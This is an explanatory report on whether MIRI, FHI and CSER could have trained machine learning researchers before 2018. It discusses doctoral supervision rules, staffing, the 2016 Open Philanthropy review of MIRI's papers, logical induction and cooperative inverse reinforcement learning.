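# Why MIRI, FHI and CSER could not train machine learning researchers before 2018

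## The three institutes and what it took to train a machine learning researcher

Much of the early research on risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) came from three institutes: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. MIRI worked almost exclusively on AI. FHI and CSER also studied biotechnology and other possible causes of human extinction or global catastrophe. Part of the three institutes' AI research was technical AI safety, meaning mathematical, computational or experimental research on making AI systems do what their designers intend.

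In the 2010s, machine learning (ML), which builds systems that learn from data or experience, became the dominant method in AI and increasingly used deep neural networks. Yet none of the three institutes regularly trained ML researchers before 2018. One explanation is that they could not, because they lacked the degrees, supervisors, thesis topics and equipment that such training required. How far that explanation holds depends largely on what "could not" means.

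### The institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI, the oldest of the three institutes, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI, their goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that giving such a system human values was a problem in itself, and the organisation turned to that problem. For a long time, though, it did little research. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the organisation consisted of Yudkowsky alone until 2004, and by 2006 it put most of its effort into outreach, including an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In early 2013, after handing over the conference and a rationality training programme to other organisations and taking its present name, it announced that it would concentrate on mathematical research (MIRI, 2013). At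 the end of that year it had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, initially for three years. Its organisational home was Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which employed its staff and approved its appointments. Its researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its long-serving researchers (Sandberg, 2024), the early institute had three salaried researchers besides the director and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. AI safety became a major focus while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, which began in 2009 as a chapter of a book on existential risk and was published separately in 2014. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical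 AI safety researchers.

CSER dates from 2012. The South China Morning Post reported that its founders were the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software entrepreneur who had helped create Skype. For its first years it was more a network than a workplace. CSER (2015) advertised up to four full-time postdoctoral posts in March 2015, and a few weeks later *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) reported that the centre still had no physical premises. That October, the University of Cambridge (2015) said it was based at the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH).

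| | MIRI | FHI | CSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2000 | 2005 | 2012 |
| Host | None: an independent nonprofit | Faculty of Philosophy, University of Oxford | CRASSH, University of Cambridge |
| Leaders around 2015 | Luke Muehlhauser, then Nate Soares | Nick Bostrom | Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn (founders); Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (executive director) |
| Research staff around 2015 | 3 at the start of the year, 6 at the end | About 18 people, including associates and support staff | 1 in September 2015, 8 in August 2016 |
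| Main subjects | Logic, decision theory and the mathematics of reliable AI | Existential risk, long-term strategy, AI safety, ethics | Evaluation of extreme technological risks, horizon-scanning, biological risk, decision theory |

The number for FHI is the least exact. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* gives a total of around 24 people after growth of one third that year, which implies about 18 in 2015, but it does not count researchers separately. The figures for MIRI come from its *2015 in review* (2016) and cover only full-time researchers. MIRI also paid several research associates at other institutions and took on three research interns that year. The source for CSER is the *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), whose list of new staff includes one person working on decision theory for advanced AI, Yang Liu, alongside specialists in horizon-scanning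 and biotechnology governance.

This report ends at 2018 because, according to Sandberg, that is when FHI began funding Oxford doctoral students whose work was close to its own. FHI also opened the Research Scholars Programme, which gave junior researchers two years at the institute.

The institutes had little time to train ML researchers before 2018. MIRI had about five years after its turn to research, and FHI had about seven after its first technical hire. CSER had little more than two years with a research team of any size. A British doctorate takes three or four years and an American one often takes five or six, so a student who joined CSER's first group of researchers would still have been working on a thesis when 2018 began. CSER's lack of ML graduates by then is therefore weak evidence that it was unable to train them.

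### The ordinary doctorate in machine learning

Between about 2012 and 2017, the usual way to become an ML researcher was to earn a doctorate (a PhD, or DPhil at Oxford). Some people moved across from software engineering, and in 2016 Google started a one-year residency that did not require a doctorate. But employers commonly asked research applicants for the degree or for the kind of publications doctoral students produced.

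The student applied to a university department, most often computer science, engineering or statistics. In the United States a committee of professors chose among the applicants, and many students chose an adviser only after arriving. In Britain a prospective supervisor normally had to agree to take the student before the department made an offer, and at Oxford and Cambridge the student also needed a college place. The supervisor was formally responsible for the student's research, suggested a first problem, knew which ideas others had already tried, and read drafts. Older students and postdoctoral researchers in the research group did much of the daily teaching. They could look at a failing program and guess what was wrong with it.

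Experiments took up most of the time. A student who wanted to improve a learning algorithm would first re-implement an existing one and check that it reproduced the published results. The student then changed something, trained the old and new versions on the same data, and compared them on examples that neither had seen during training. If the new version did better, the student removed its components one at a time to find out which accounted for the gain. Often it did no better, and the student had to decide whether the idea was wrong or the program had a mistake in it. This judgement is hard to learn from textbooks, which is one reason the research group mattered so much. Some students worked on theory and proved results about algorithms, with few or no experiments, but they too wrote for readers who knew the existing ML literature.

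Researchers published their results at conferences more than in journals, mainly at Neural Information Processing Systems, then known as NIPS, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Anonymous reviewers read a paper of about eight pages, and the authors replied to their criticisms. In these years NIPS accepted between a fifth and a quarter of submissions. The conferences also ran workshops, which had lighter reviewing and suited unfinished work. After several years the student combined a few papers, with an introduction and a survey of the field, into a thesis. British universities appointed two examiners, normally one internal and one external, who questioned the student in person. In the United States a committee that included the adviser did the same job. Both the examiners and the committee had to accept the thesis as a contribution to their own discipline.

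A student who completed all this could do ML research and had a credential, a publication record and colleagues who could give advice, write references and offer jobs. A doctorate supplies these together, but they can be acquired separately, and the institutes were better placed to provide some than others.

MIRI could bring a newcomer into its own kind of research without a university. It kept a web page of recommended courses for would-be researchers, and credits the page with enabling Nate Soares to learn enough mathematics to attend one of its workshops in 2013. Two years later he was running the organisation. But Soares learned mathematics for MIRI's problems, and one case of fast self-teaching is weak evidence for a general method.

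The credential, however, can come only from a body with the power to award degrees. Among the institutes, at least CSER cared about it. Its call for applicants, *One week left for CSER researcher applications*, asked for a research proposal from someone "with a relevant doctorate". FHI also chose someone a university had already trained when it hired Jan Leike in 2016. Leike had taken his doctorate in Australia under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and that year he won the best student paper award at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence for a paper Hutter co-authored.

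A junior researcher could start a publication record at an institute. Owain Evans, a research fellow at FHI, ran an internship programme in AI safety and ML. FHI reports that in 2016 he led two papers on the border between those fields, which he and his co-authors presented at NIPS workshops. One of the co-authors, David Abel, was an FHI intern. This was the closest any of the three institutes came in these years to the ordinary training of an ML student, but it was brief and led to workshop papers rather than a degree.

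MIRI brought 35 researchers to its five workshops in 2013. Fifteen of them had doctorates, nine in mathematics and four in computer science, and only three of the 35 were assistant professors or more senior faculty. An aspiring ML researcher would have met few people there who could supervise a thesis or offer a place in a laboratory, though someone who wanted to work in mathematical logic would have met useful colleagues.

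### The claim and its premises

The explanation that the institutes could not train ML researchers rests on an argument with two premises:

1. Training an ML researcher required a route to a degree, supervisors competent in the field, topics that would pass as ML theses, and the means to carry out experiments.
2. Before 2018 MIRI, FHI and CSER lacked these things.
3. Therefore they could not train ML researchers.

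If all four requirements are strictly necessary, an institute that lacked even one of them could not train ML researchers. That makes the argument easy to defend, perhaps too easy. The first premise is close to a definition if "training" means awarding a doctorate. It is much weaker if training means teaching someone to do good ML research, because the Google residency did that without awarding a degree and FHI's internships did some of it. Under either definition, competent supervision is still necessary, because ML researchers need to be trained by people who already know how to do the work.

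The second premise, that the institutes lacked these requirements, is a factual claim. To establish it, one has to show that they neither had the requirements nor could have obtained them elsewhere with reasonable effort. An institute with no doctoral programme or ML professor of its own may still have access to both. FHI and CSER belonged to universities that awarded doctorates in computer science and engineering, so a student in one of those departments could in principle have had a supervisor there and an adviser at the institute. MIRI would have needed an agreement with an outside university.

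In the conclusion, "could not" may mean that an institute lacked the legal power to do something. MIRI, for example, could not award a PhD however many ML experts it employed, because it was a donor-funded nonprofit outside any university. University statutes, admissions rules and the terms of staff appointments give fairly clear answers to questions about legal power.

It may also mean that an institute had no practical capacity. An organisation with a single researcher, as CSER had in September 2015, can hardly run a training programme, whatever its legal position. Capacity depends on staff numbers, staff expertise, budgets, and access to compute, the processing power used to train and test ML models. It comes in degrees and changes over time, so a claim about it needs a date. MIRI, for example, had one full-time researcher in December 2013 and six in December 2015.

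People may also say "could not" of an institute that never intended to do the thing, though strictly speaking this is a misuse of the words. The institutes' plans are partly public. MIRI listed what it would do in 2013 to produce research: hold mathematics workshops, write up open problems, host visiting fellows and possibly hire mathematicians. ML training was not on the list. The disciplines in CSER's call for applicants ranged from economics and arms control policy to conservation studies and philosophy and did not include computer science, although the call presented them only as examples.

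Capacity and intention are also hard to separate over several years, because an institute hires people to suit its plans. Suppose an institute chooses to work on mathematics in 2013 and recruits logicians until 2016. By then it can't train ML researchers because nobody there can supervise an ML thesis, but that shortage is a result of its choice in 2013.

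## Degrees and supervisors: who could admit and guide a doctoral student

### Awarding, admitting and supervising

Universities award doctorates, but a department or faculty admits the students and appoints their supervisors. FHI and CSER could not admit doctoral students in computing or engineering at their universities, and their researchers could supervise such students only if the department agreed.

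At Oxford an applicant applied for a specific course, such as the DPhil in Computer Science or in Engineering Science, and the department that ran it decided whether to admit them. Students began on probation, and after about a year assessors from the department judged whether the project could become a thesis, so the department kept some control over the topic well after admission. Oxford also expected departments to choose supervisors whose posts would probably last until the student finished. FHI's host, the Faculty of Philosophy, had its own doctoral programme, but its students graduated in philosophy.

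Cambridge gave the equivalent powers to degree committees, which recommended applicants for admission and appointed supervisors. According to a note in the university's list of computing doctorates, which names a supervisor for each thesis, a thesis from the computing department may be missing because the degree committee for another subject, such as mathematics or engineering, may have approved it. A student could therefore work in one part of the university and take the degree through another. CSER was based at CRASSH, a research centre without a doctoral programme, so a CSER student in ML would have needed a place in the Computer Laboratory or the Department of Engineering, which housed Cambridge's main ML group.

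The Cambridge list also has space for a co-supervisor, and a researcher at an institute could have filled that role. Neither university's ordinary rules prevented this. FHI and CSER could therefore have helped a student earn a doctorate, but only if a professor was willing and the department trusted the institute's researcher to guide part of an ML thesis.

MIRI could not award degrees, admit doctoral students or appoint their supervisors. At the nearby University of California, Berkeley, dissertation committees normally consisted of members of the university's Academic Senate, and outsiders could join only by exception. *Our Team* lists the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell among MIRI's advisers. But an adviser who occasionally comments on a paper does not replace a supervisor, who meets a student every week or two for years.

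### FHI's appointments

If FHI had employed a professor of machine learning, Oxford's computing or engineering department might have accepted that person as a supervisor. But according to Sandberg, senior appointments from disciplines outside philosophy were "nearly impossible to arrange".

A philosophy faculty has little reason to appoint a professor of ML, and its members would struggle to judge candidates in a field whose papers they do not read. The faculty might also have to pay the salary once a donor's grant ran out. A computing department could judge the candidates, but it would want a new professor to teach its own students and fit its own research plans. A joint post would have needed approval from both, and usually from a college as well.

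Sandberg also recalls that outside faculty members sat on FHI's appointment panels, and that this constrained some research hires in the institute's early years because candidates' work had to make sense to other academics. Such panels make it hard to appoint someone with an odd publication record and an unusual subject, but a good ML researcher with papers at the main conferences would have had the sort of record they like. The lack of a department to house the post, and of permanent money to pay for it, was a bigger obstacle to hiring one.

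FHI's short contracts were a further difficulty. Sandberg describes terms of two or three years, while an Oxford doctorate took three or four. Without a renewal, a researcher on a two-year contract would leave at least a year before a student who started on the same day could finish, and a three-year contract would cover only a three-year doctorate. The overlap would have been shorter in practice, since a new researcher would have had to wait for the next round of admissions to take a student. FHI did renew contracts, and both Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong stayed for many years. But a department choosing a supervisor in 2014 could not rely on a renewal in 2016 that depended on future donations.

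Short contracts were a greater obstacle to supervising a doctoral student alone than to sharing the supervision, and FHI became better able to share it over time. Armstrong, its technical hire of 2011, had an Oxford doctorate in mathematics. Jan Leike, who arrived in 2016, had one in a subject much closer to ML, but he had only just finished it, and departments do not normally give a newly qualified postdoctoral researcher sole charge of a doctoral student. So by 2016 FHI had someone who could plausibly have been the second supervisor of an ML thesis, but still nobody who could have been the first.

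Sandberg wrote his history after Oxford had closed FHI, and he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. His claim about senior hires fits the outcome, since the technical appointments of 2011, 2012 and 2016 were all below professorial rank. But it applies only to FHI's own staff. Oxford already employed several ML professors, and FHI could work with them without appointing them.

### CSER's researchers and Cambridge's ML group

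Senior academics were involved in CSER's first projects. When the centre advertised for postdoctoral researchers in 2015, it offered work with the economist Partha Dasgupta on the ethics of extreme technological risk, and with the conservation biologist William Sutherland on horizon-scanning. Robert Doubleday, of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, and Martin Rees led a project on responsible innovation. That project included AI as one relevant technology, alongside virology and synthetic biology, but none of the four academics worked in machine learning.

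Applicants with other interests could propose their own projects, and CSER expected to draw on its Cambridge advisers to supervise them. One likely area was decision theory for AI safety, which interested Huw Price. Yang Liu, whom CSER hired to work on it, came closest to technical AI safety among the centre's new staff. Decision theory uses definitions and proofs to study how a rational agent should choose, and does not involve training a model on data. A doctoral student could have learned a good deal from Liu about the foundations of decision theory, but an engineering department would not have accepted him as the supervisor of a thesis on neural networks.

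CSER's closest formal tie to Cambridge's ML group was through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Cambridge opened in 2016. Price, one of CSER's founders, was its academic director, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of engineering and a leading member of the ML group, was deputy director. This role did not make Ghahramani a member of CSER's staff, and there is no sign before 2018 of a joint post or shared doctoral places between CSER and his group. Informal contact leaves few public traces, so there may have been more of it than the record shows.

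In most respects CSER was better placed than FHI to find a supervisor. It was close to one of Europe's strongest ML groups, and a CSER founder was on good terms with one of that group's professors. But CSER had no researchers until late 2015, and when it hired them it looked mainly for skills other than ML.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI's legal position is clear, so the remaining question is whether its researchers had the expertise to teach someone to do ML research, if a university had been willing to provide the degree. The most detailed evidence comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was deciding in 2016 how much money to give MIRI. One of its investigators was Daniel Dewey, whom FHI had hired for a technical role in 2012. He spent about 100 hours on understanding MIRI's research agenda.

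Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. At its request, the selection favoured newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute. It also preferred recent work because Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers, had collaborated with MIRI earlier. All five results belonged to Agent Foundations, MIRI's programme on the mathematics of idealised reasoning.

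*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, described software that lets a theorem prover reason about proofs in its own logic. The other four concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the result of a calculation that nobody has yet done, such as a very distant digit of π. They were *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Kosoy; *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, two papers by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues; and an unpublished result called logical induction, which MIRI presented in person.

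Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers, and two of them read each written work. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven professors of computer science and one graduate student as external reviewers. It found only one external reviewer for the theorem-proving paper, because few people had the right background. MIRI had asked to keep logical induction confidential, so it had no external reviewers and only Dewey and Christiano assessed it. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

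Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had sent Open Philanthropy his expectations beforehand. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) includes them along with his replies. The table compares his probabilities with the results.

| Work | External reviewers | Technical advisers | Soares's forecast of external opinion (bad / indifferent / good) | Reception |
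|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 1 | 2 | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 2 | 2 | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 2 | 20% / 60% / 20% | Defensible, but of limited interest |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 2 | 2 | 35% / 57% / 8% | A small result, with doubts about the proofs |
| Logical induction | None | Christiano, with Dewey | None | Not yet written up |

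Open Philanthropy judged relevance and progress separately. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the problems in Agent Foundations would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI. Some thought that solutions could help but would be hard to find. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its overall view of relevance particularly tentative. Christiano, who had thought about such questions longest, tended to be the most favourable.

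The reviewers judged the progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the theorem-proving paper as a notable exception. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' discussion by saying that the output it had reviewed was about what one might expect in one to three years from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". The advisers thought the word "unsupervised" was important because they believed a supervised student would have produced substantially more in the same time.

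Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $500,000. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers.

The comparison is a poor measure of productivity. At MIRI's 2015 staffing levels, 18 months of work amounted to roughly seven researcher-years, which looks very bad against one to three student-years. But the reviewers saw a selection of MIRI's output, weighted towards recent hires, and at least one author, Kumar, had done much of his share from outside the organisation. The individual estimates also varied widely. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains two external opinions on how hard *Asymptotic Convergence* would be to reproduce. One reviewer thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor with the right knowledge would need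 a couple of weeks, and a month or two to write out a correct argument. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two".

The theorem-proving paper's external reviewer, by contrast, estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer added that universities could produce a few more each year but mostly trained their students in more fashionable subjects.

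### What a supervisor might have changed

The criticisms of *Asymptotic Convergence* are the most useful for judging supervision, because the paper was in a field that already had specialists. Online learning is the branch of ML theory that studies programs that predict one outcome after another and learn from each result. Usually the program can consult a set of prediction rules, called experts, and tries to do almost as well as the best of them. Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor studied the case where the delay before each result can grow without limit, because harder calculations take longer to finish. They showed that under such delays no program can be guaranteed to do almost as well as the best expert. They then assumed that one expert always makes the best prediction that the available results allow, and proved that their algorithm's losses approach that expert's.

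One external reviewer thought the negative result was new but trivial. The reviewer also found a relevant paper the authors had missed, said they had misdescribed another, and pointed to gaps in the central proof that they could probably fix with considerable effort. An internal reviewer thought the proof was complicated for the field and could not tell whether the authors needed a different approach or did not know the literature well enough.

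Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications. Soares also admitted, regarding the notation, that "we aren't natives to this subfield". But when the reviewer asked why the paper had not used a standard algorithm that gives more weight to experts with better records, he replied that it contained an example constructed to show that this algorithm fails.

A supervisor who specialised in online learning would very likely have caught the missing citation and the unclear steps in a draft, and might also have advised against studying the problem at all. The paper's second external reviewer considered unbounded delays too general to analyse properly and of no practical use, and a student who heard this in the first month would probably have chosen another topic. MIRI's researchers had wanted to study the problem because hardly anyone else would. Working without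 such a supervisor left them free to do so, but made the paper less clear and less rigorous.

*Inductive Coherence* drew a similar but blunter complaint. One external reviewer called its authors smart but said that they had "no real computer science sensibilities", while praising the sensibilities of MIRI's advisers. The reviewer admitted to having looked at MIRI's other papers only briefly. But if the remark is even partly right, the advisers' knowledge was not reaching MIRI's daily research.

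### The dispute over the comparison

In MIRI's response (2016), Soares wrote that the criticisms were reasonable or would take longer conversations to resolve, and that the reviews had mostly matched his low-confidence predictions.

Soares's predictions partly matched the reviews. He had expected most external reviewers to find the mathematics correct and the motivation unclear, and this was roughly what happened with the papers on logical uncertainty. He had given the theorem-proving paper only a 10% chance of a good external opinion, but it received the best reviews. He had also said that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer believed he had found some.

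Even the successful predictions do little to defend the work because, as Open Philanthropy pointed out, MIRI expected a cool reception whether or not it had made substantial progress. The reception does show that computer science professors who read the papers without discussing them at length mostly did not see their importance. That would have been a serious handicap for a student hoping to enter the profession through those papers.

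Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky had written comments, which Soares later published, arguing that difficulty was the wrong test. He thought that ideas usable in a safe AI system would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would feel that anyone could have found them. A complicated proof, in his view, was more often a sign that researchers were still confused. If he was right, asking how quickly a graduate student could reproduce a result misses the value of posing the question that the result answers.

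In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), Owen Cotton-Barratt made a related objection from a more independent position. He worked at FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, did not fully endorse MIRI's approach, and was donating to MIRI for the first time. He called the comparison with an unsupervised student "bemusingly unfair". He thought much of MIRI's contribution was to state problems in technical terms for the first time, after which the solutions may be easy. He found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented mathematics doctoral students he knew at Oxford, whereas Open Philanthropy's wording suggested a much lower standard.

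He also doubted the point about supervision, because quick progress is easier when filling in the details of an established field than when laying the foundations of a new one. But he acknowledged that MIRI had often written unclearly and that a supervisor could have helped with this.

Steinhardt, one of the four technical advisers, replied in the discussion below the post that the reviewers had cared about building theory as well as proving theorems. He quoted external reviewers who had asked whether MIRI's definitions suited the problems that motivated them. Cotton-Barratt accepted that theory-building had been a significant part of the review. They still disagreed about what to conclude when researchers cannot explain clearly why their work matters. Cotton-Barratt was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, and he thought Open Philanthropy was more sceptical.

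The following year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant, $3.75 million, relying heavily on one anonymous expert's favourable review of logical induction. No external reviewer had assessed this result in 2016. It combined the aims of *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*, which Soares had said were interesting mainly as a pair. The later grant does not show that the reviewers misjudged the separate papers, but it makes the comparison weaker evidence of what MIRI's researchers could do.

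None of this made MIRI a suitable place to learn ML. Cotton-Barratt's objection depends on Agent Foundations being a new field, which nobody had yet mastered and so nobody could supervise in the ordinary sense. ML had hundreds of potential supervisors, but MIRI employed none of them. Open Philanthropy found that MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience of ML, except for Taylor, whom MIRI had recently hired. Cotton-Barratt himself thought that MIRI's researchers often lacked the background for ML-oriented work. Taylor could have taught a colleague to run experiments, but a department would hardly have relied on her alone to supervise a doctoral thesis.

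This finding dates from 2016, and MIRI's staff later changed. Sam Eisenstat, for example, had worked at Google on building deep learning models automatically before he joined MIRI as a researcher. At MIRI he worked on logical uncertainty.

### Cases that separate the degree from the supervisor

Several people combined work for MIRI with doctoral study elsewhere. According to MIRI's staff page, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Inductive Coherence*, was completing a doctorate in computer science at the University of Southern California. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen joined MIRI in June 2017 while on leave from Berkeley's doctoral programme in logic. Katja Grace worked on the history and likely effects of AI at AI Impacts, a project connected with MIRI, and was "sometimes" a doctoral student in logic at Carnegie Mellon University.

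Although MIRI could not award degrees, these people still enrolled for doctorates at universities. None of them was taking an ML degree under MIRI's guidance, however. Demski had researched cognitive architectures, which are general designs for an artificial mind, and Benson-Tilsen had to interrupt his degree to work at MIRI full time. The universities provided the degrees and the supervision, while MIRI provided a job or a set of problems.

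Kumar submitted his doctoral dissertation, *Self-compilation and self-verification* (2016), on the formal verification of software, at Cambridge in May 2015. The theorem-proving paper appeared at a conference that August and built partly on his earlier work. Soares said that MIRI had put the paper forward for review mainly because of Kumar's contribution. The one paper that clearly impressed the external reviewers therefore owed much to someone a university had just trained in that field.

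Garrabrant also had a doctorate, in mathematics from the University of California, Los Angeles, and he was the first author of both papers that reviewers received coolly. He had worked on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, so his training had not made him an expert in online learning. The two men differed in whether anyone had taught them the field they were writing about. A comparison of two people is only weak evidence, but it suggests that the supervisor mattered more than the degree.

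Google's Brain Residency is stronger evidence, because it did not involve a degree at all. Google chose the first class of 27 residents from more than 2,000 applicants. Some had just finished a bachelor's degree, and others had doctorates in different subjects. They worked on research projects with members of Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, and several published at ML conferences. Christopher Olah, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers, had become a researcher at Google Brain without a university degree.

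Google chose so few of its applicants that the residents' success reflects selection as much as training. Many of them might have learned ML quickly anywhere. Google also had many experienced researchers to mentor them and the computing resources of one of the world's largest technology companies. The residency therefore does not show that a small institute with one or two suitable mentors could have done the same.

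Oxford also had an ML academic, Michael Osborne, who could supervise doctoral students in the subject in the Department of Engineering Science. Sandberg says that Osborne worked with the economist Carl Frey in the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which began in 2011 and was linked to FHI. The Oxford Martin School, which had also funded FHI at its start, existed partly to bring together people from separate faculties.

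Osborne and Frey used machine learning to estimate which occupations computers might take over. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, trained a statistical classifier on those examples, and applied it to 702 occupations. This produced the widely quoted figure that 47% of jobs may be at risk, which Sandberg considers widely misunderstood. The work continued in a separate Oxford Martin programme on technology and employment.

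FHI had contact with an ML supervisor, Osborne, from early in the decade, so the argument cannot rest on a lack of supervisors. Neither FHI's hiring rules nor its short contracts would have prevented him from supervising a student jointly with Armstrong or Leike. The collaboration that took place was about the labour market, and it is unclear whether anyone suggested a joint doctoral student in technical AI safety. If someone had, Osborne's department would still have had to accept the student's topic as engineering or ML, and much of FHI's technical research did not look like either.

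## Research agendas and the requirements of a machine learning thesis

### What a topic needed

A topic that worked as an ML thesis usually met four requirements:

- Examiners recognised the question as one that belonged to their field.
- The method gave some result within months, so that a student could drop a bad idea and still finish.
- There was a standard of comparison, such as an algorithm to beat or a mathematical bound to improve.
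- ML conferences would accept papers on it.

Theoretical work could meet these requirements. A student of online learning could prove that a new algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the best earlier one and send the proof to the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT). A topic did not have to meet all four requirements from the start, because a good supervisor could often suggest a smaller version of the problem or a known algorithm to compare against.

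### Logical uncertainty

MIRI's work on Agent Foundations described ideal reasoners, usually without considering how to build one. At a public question session in October 2016, Jessica Taylor explained that MIRI's researchers assumed some capability already existed, such as unlimited computing power, and worked out how one could in principle use it to reach a given goal (MIRI, 2016). Most other AI researchers tried to build practical systems that would reach the goal.

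Logical uncertainty is a good example. Someone may know how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π and still be unsure what it is. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) points out that ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of doubt. Under one of the theory's laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let B be the claim that the digit is a 7. If B is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of B, and of every other mathematical truth, as of 1 + 1 = 2.

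Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this demand with a weaker one, which they described as a market:

1. A theorem-proving program publishes a growing list of proven statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
2. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every mathematical sentence. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents amounts to a probability of 50%.
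3. Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell shares at these prices. They may take longer over their decisions each day, but their running time can grow no faster than a polynomial in n.
4. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. To work these out, one values its shares in every way that the statements proven so far still allow.

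A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices. A trader doesn't need to know any mathematics to profit from inconsistent prices. If a share in a sentence and a share in its negation together cost 80 cents, a trader can buy both and make 20 cents, because exactly one of them will pay $1.

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for any such list of proven statements. Garrabrant and colleagues proved it by constructing one. They gave each trader a budget and scaled down any trade that might overspend it. Then they combined all the traders, with every whole-number budget, into one large trader. The k-th trader with a budget of b dollars received the weight 2^(−k−b), so the combined trader can never lose more than $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader would exploit it too. Each day the algorithm takes the combined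 trader's strategy and sets prices at which that strategy can gain almost nothing. The permitted gains shrink fast enough that their total stays finite, so neither the combined trader nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

The construction works only if traders react smoothly to prices. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. A trader that shifts smoothly from buying to selling always has a price at which it does neither.

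Several results follow from the single condition that no trader can exploit the market. The price of every sentence eventually settles. If a price kept moving below p − ε and then above p + ε, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 2ε each time. When a program can efficiently list a sequence of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them probabilities close to 1, often long before they are proved. If there is no quick way to predict distant digits of π, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to each claim that such a digit is a 7.

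Garrabrant and colleagues ran no experiments on a learning system, such as training a model on data or comparing its predictions with those of another program. When they wrote that a logical inductor "learns" something, they meant that its prices approach the right value as the number of days goes to infinity. They also proved that there is no general way to compute how many days that takes, because it could be used to decide which statements are provable, which is impossible. An ML examiner would normally ask how well a method does after a given number of examples. Garrabrant and colleagues stated that logical inductors were not for practical use.

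Logical induction was still closer to ML than this suggests. It combines many simple predictors and rewards the successful ones, which is a standard ML technique, and Garrabrant and colleagues hoped their version would lead to useful algorithms. A supervisor in learning theory might have asked a student to find a restricted class of sentences for which the prices settle quickly, and that could have become a conventional thesis chapter.

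### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A problem from the same year fitted ML much better, although it had a similar motive. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) addressed how to get machines to pursue what people actually want, and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on what could happen otherwise. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student in Berkeley's computer science department, and his co-authors, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, were professors there.

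Reinforcement learning trains an agent, by trial and error, to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and works out which reward would explain the behaviour. ML researchers had studied it since about 2000, usually assuming that the person simply performs the task as well as possible. But someone who makes coffee efficiently and in silence is a worse teacher than someone who slows down, explains the steps and shows where the spare coffee is.

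The paper describes the situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, represented by one or more numbers, θ. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. At every step, both see the state of the world, choose an action and see what the other did. The robot has a reason to learn about θ because its reward depends on it, and the human has a reason to teach because a better-informed robot will get more reward for them both.

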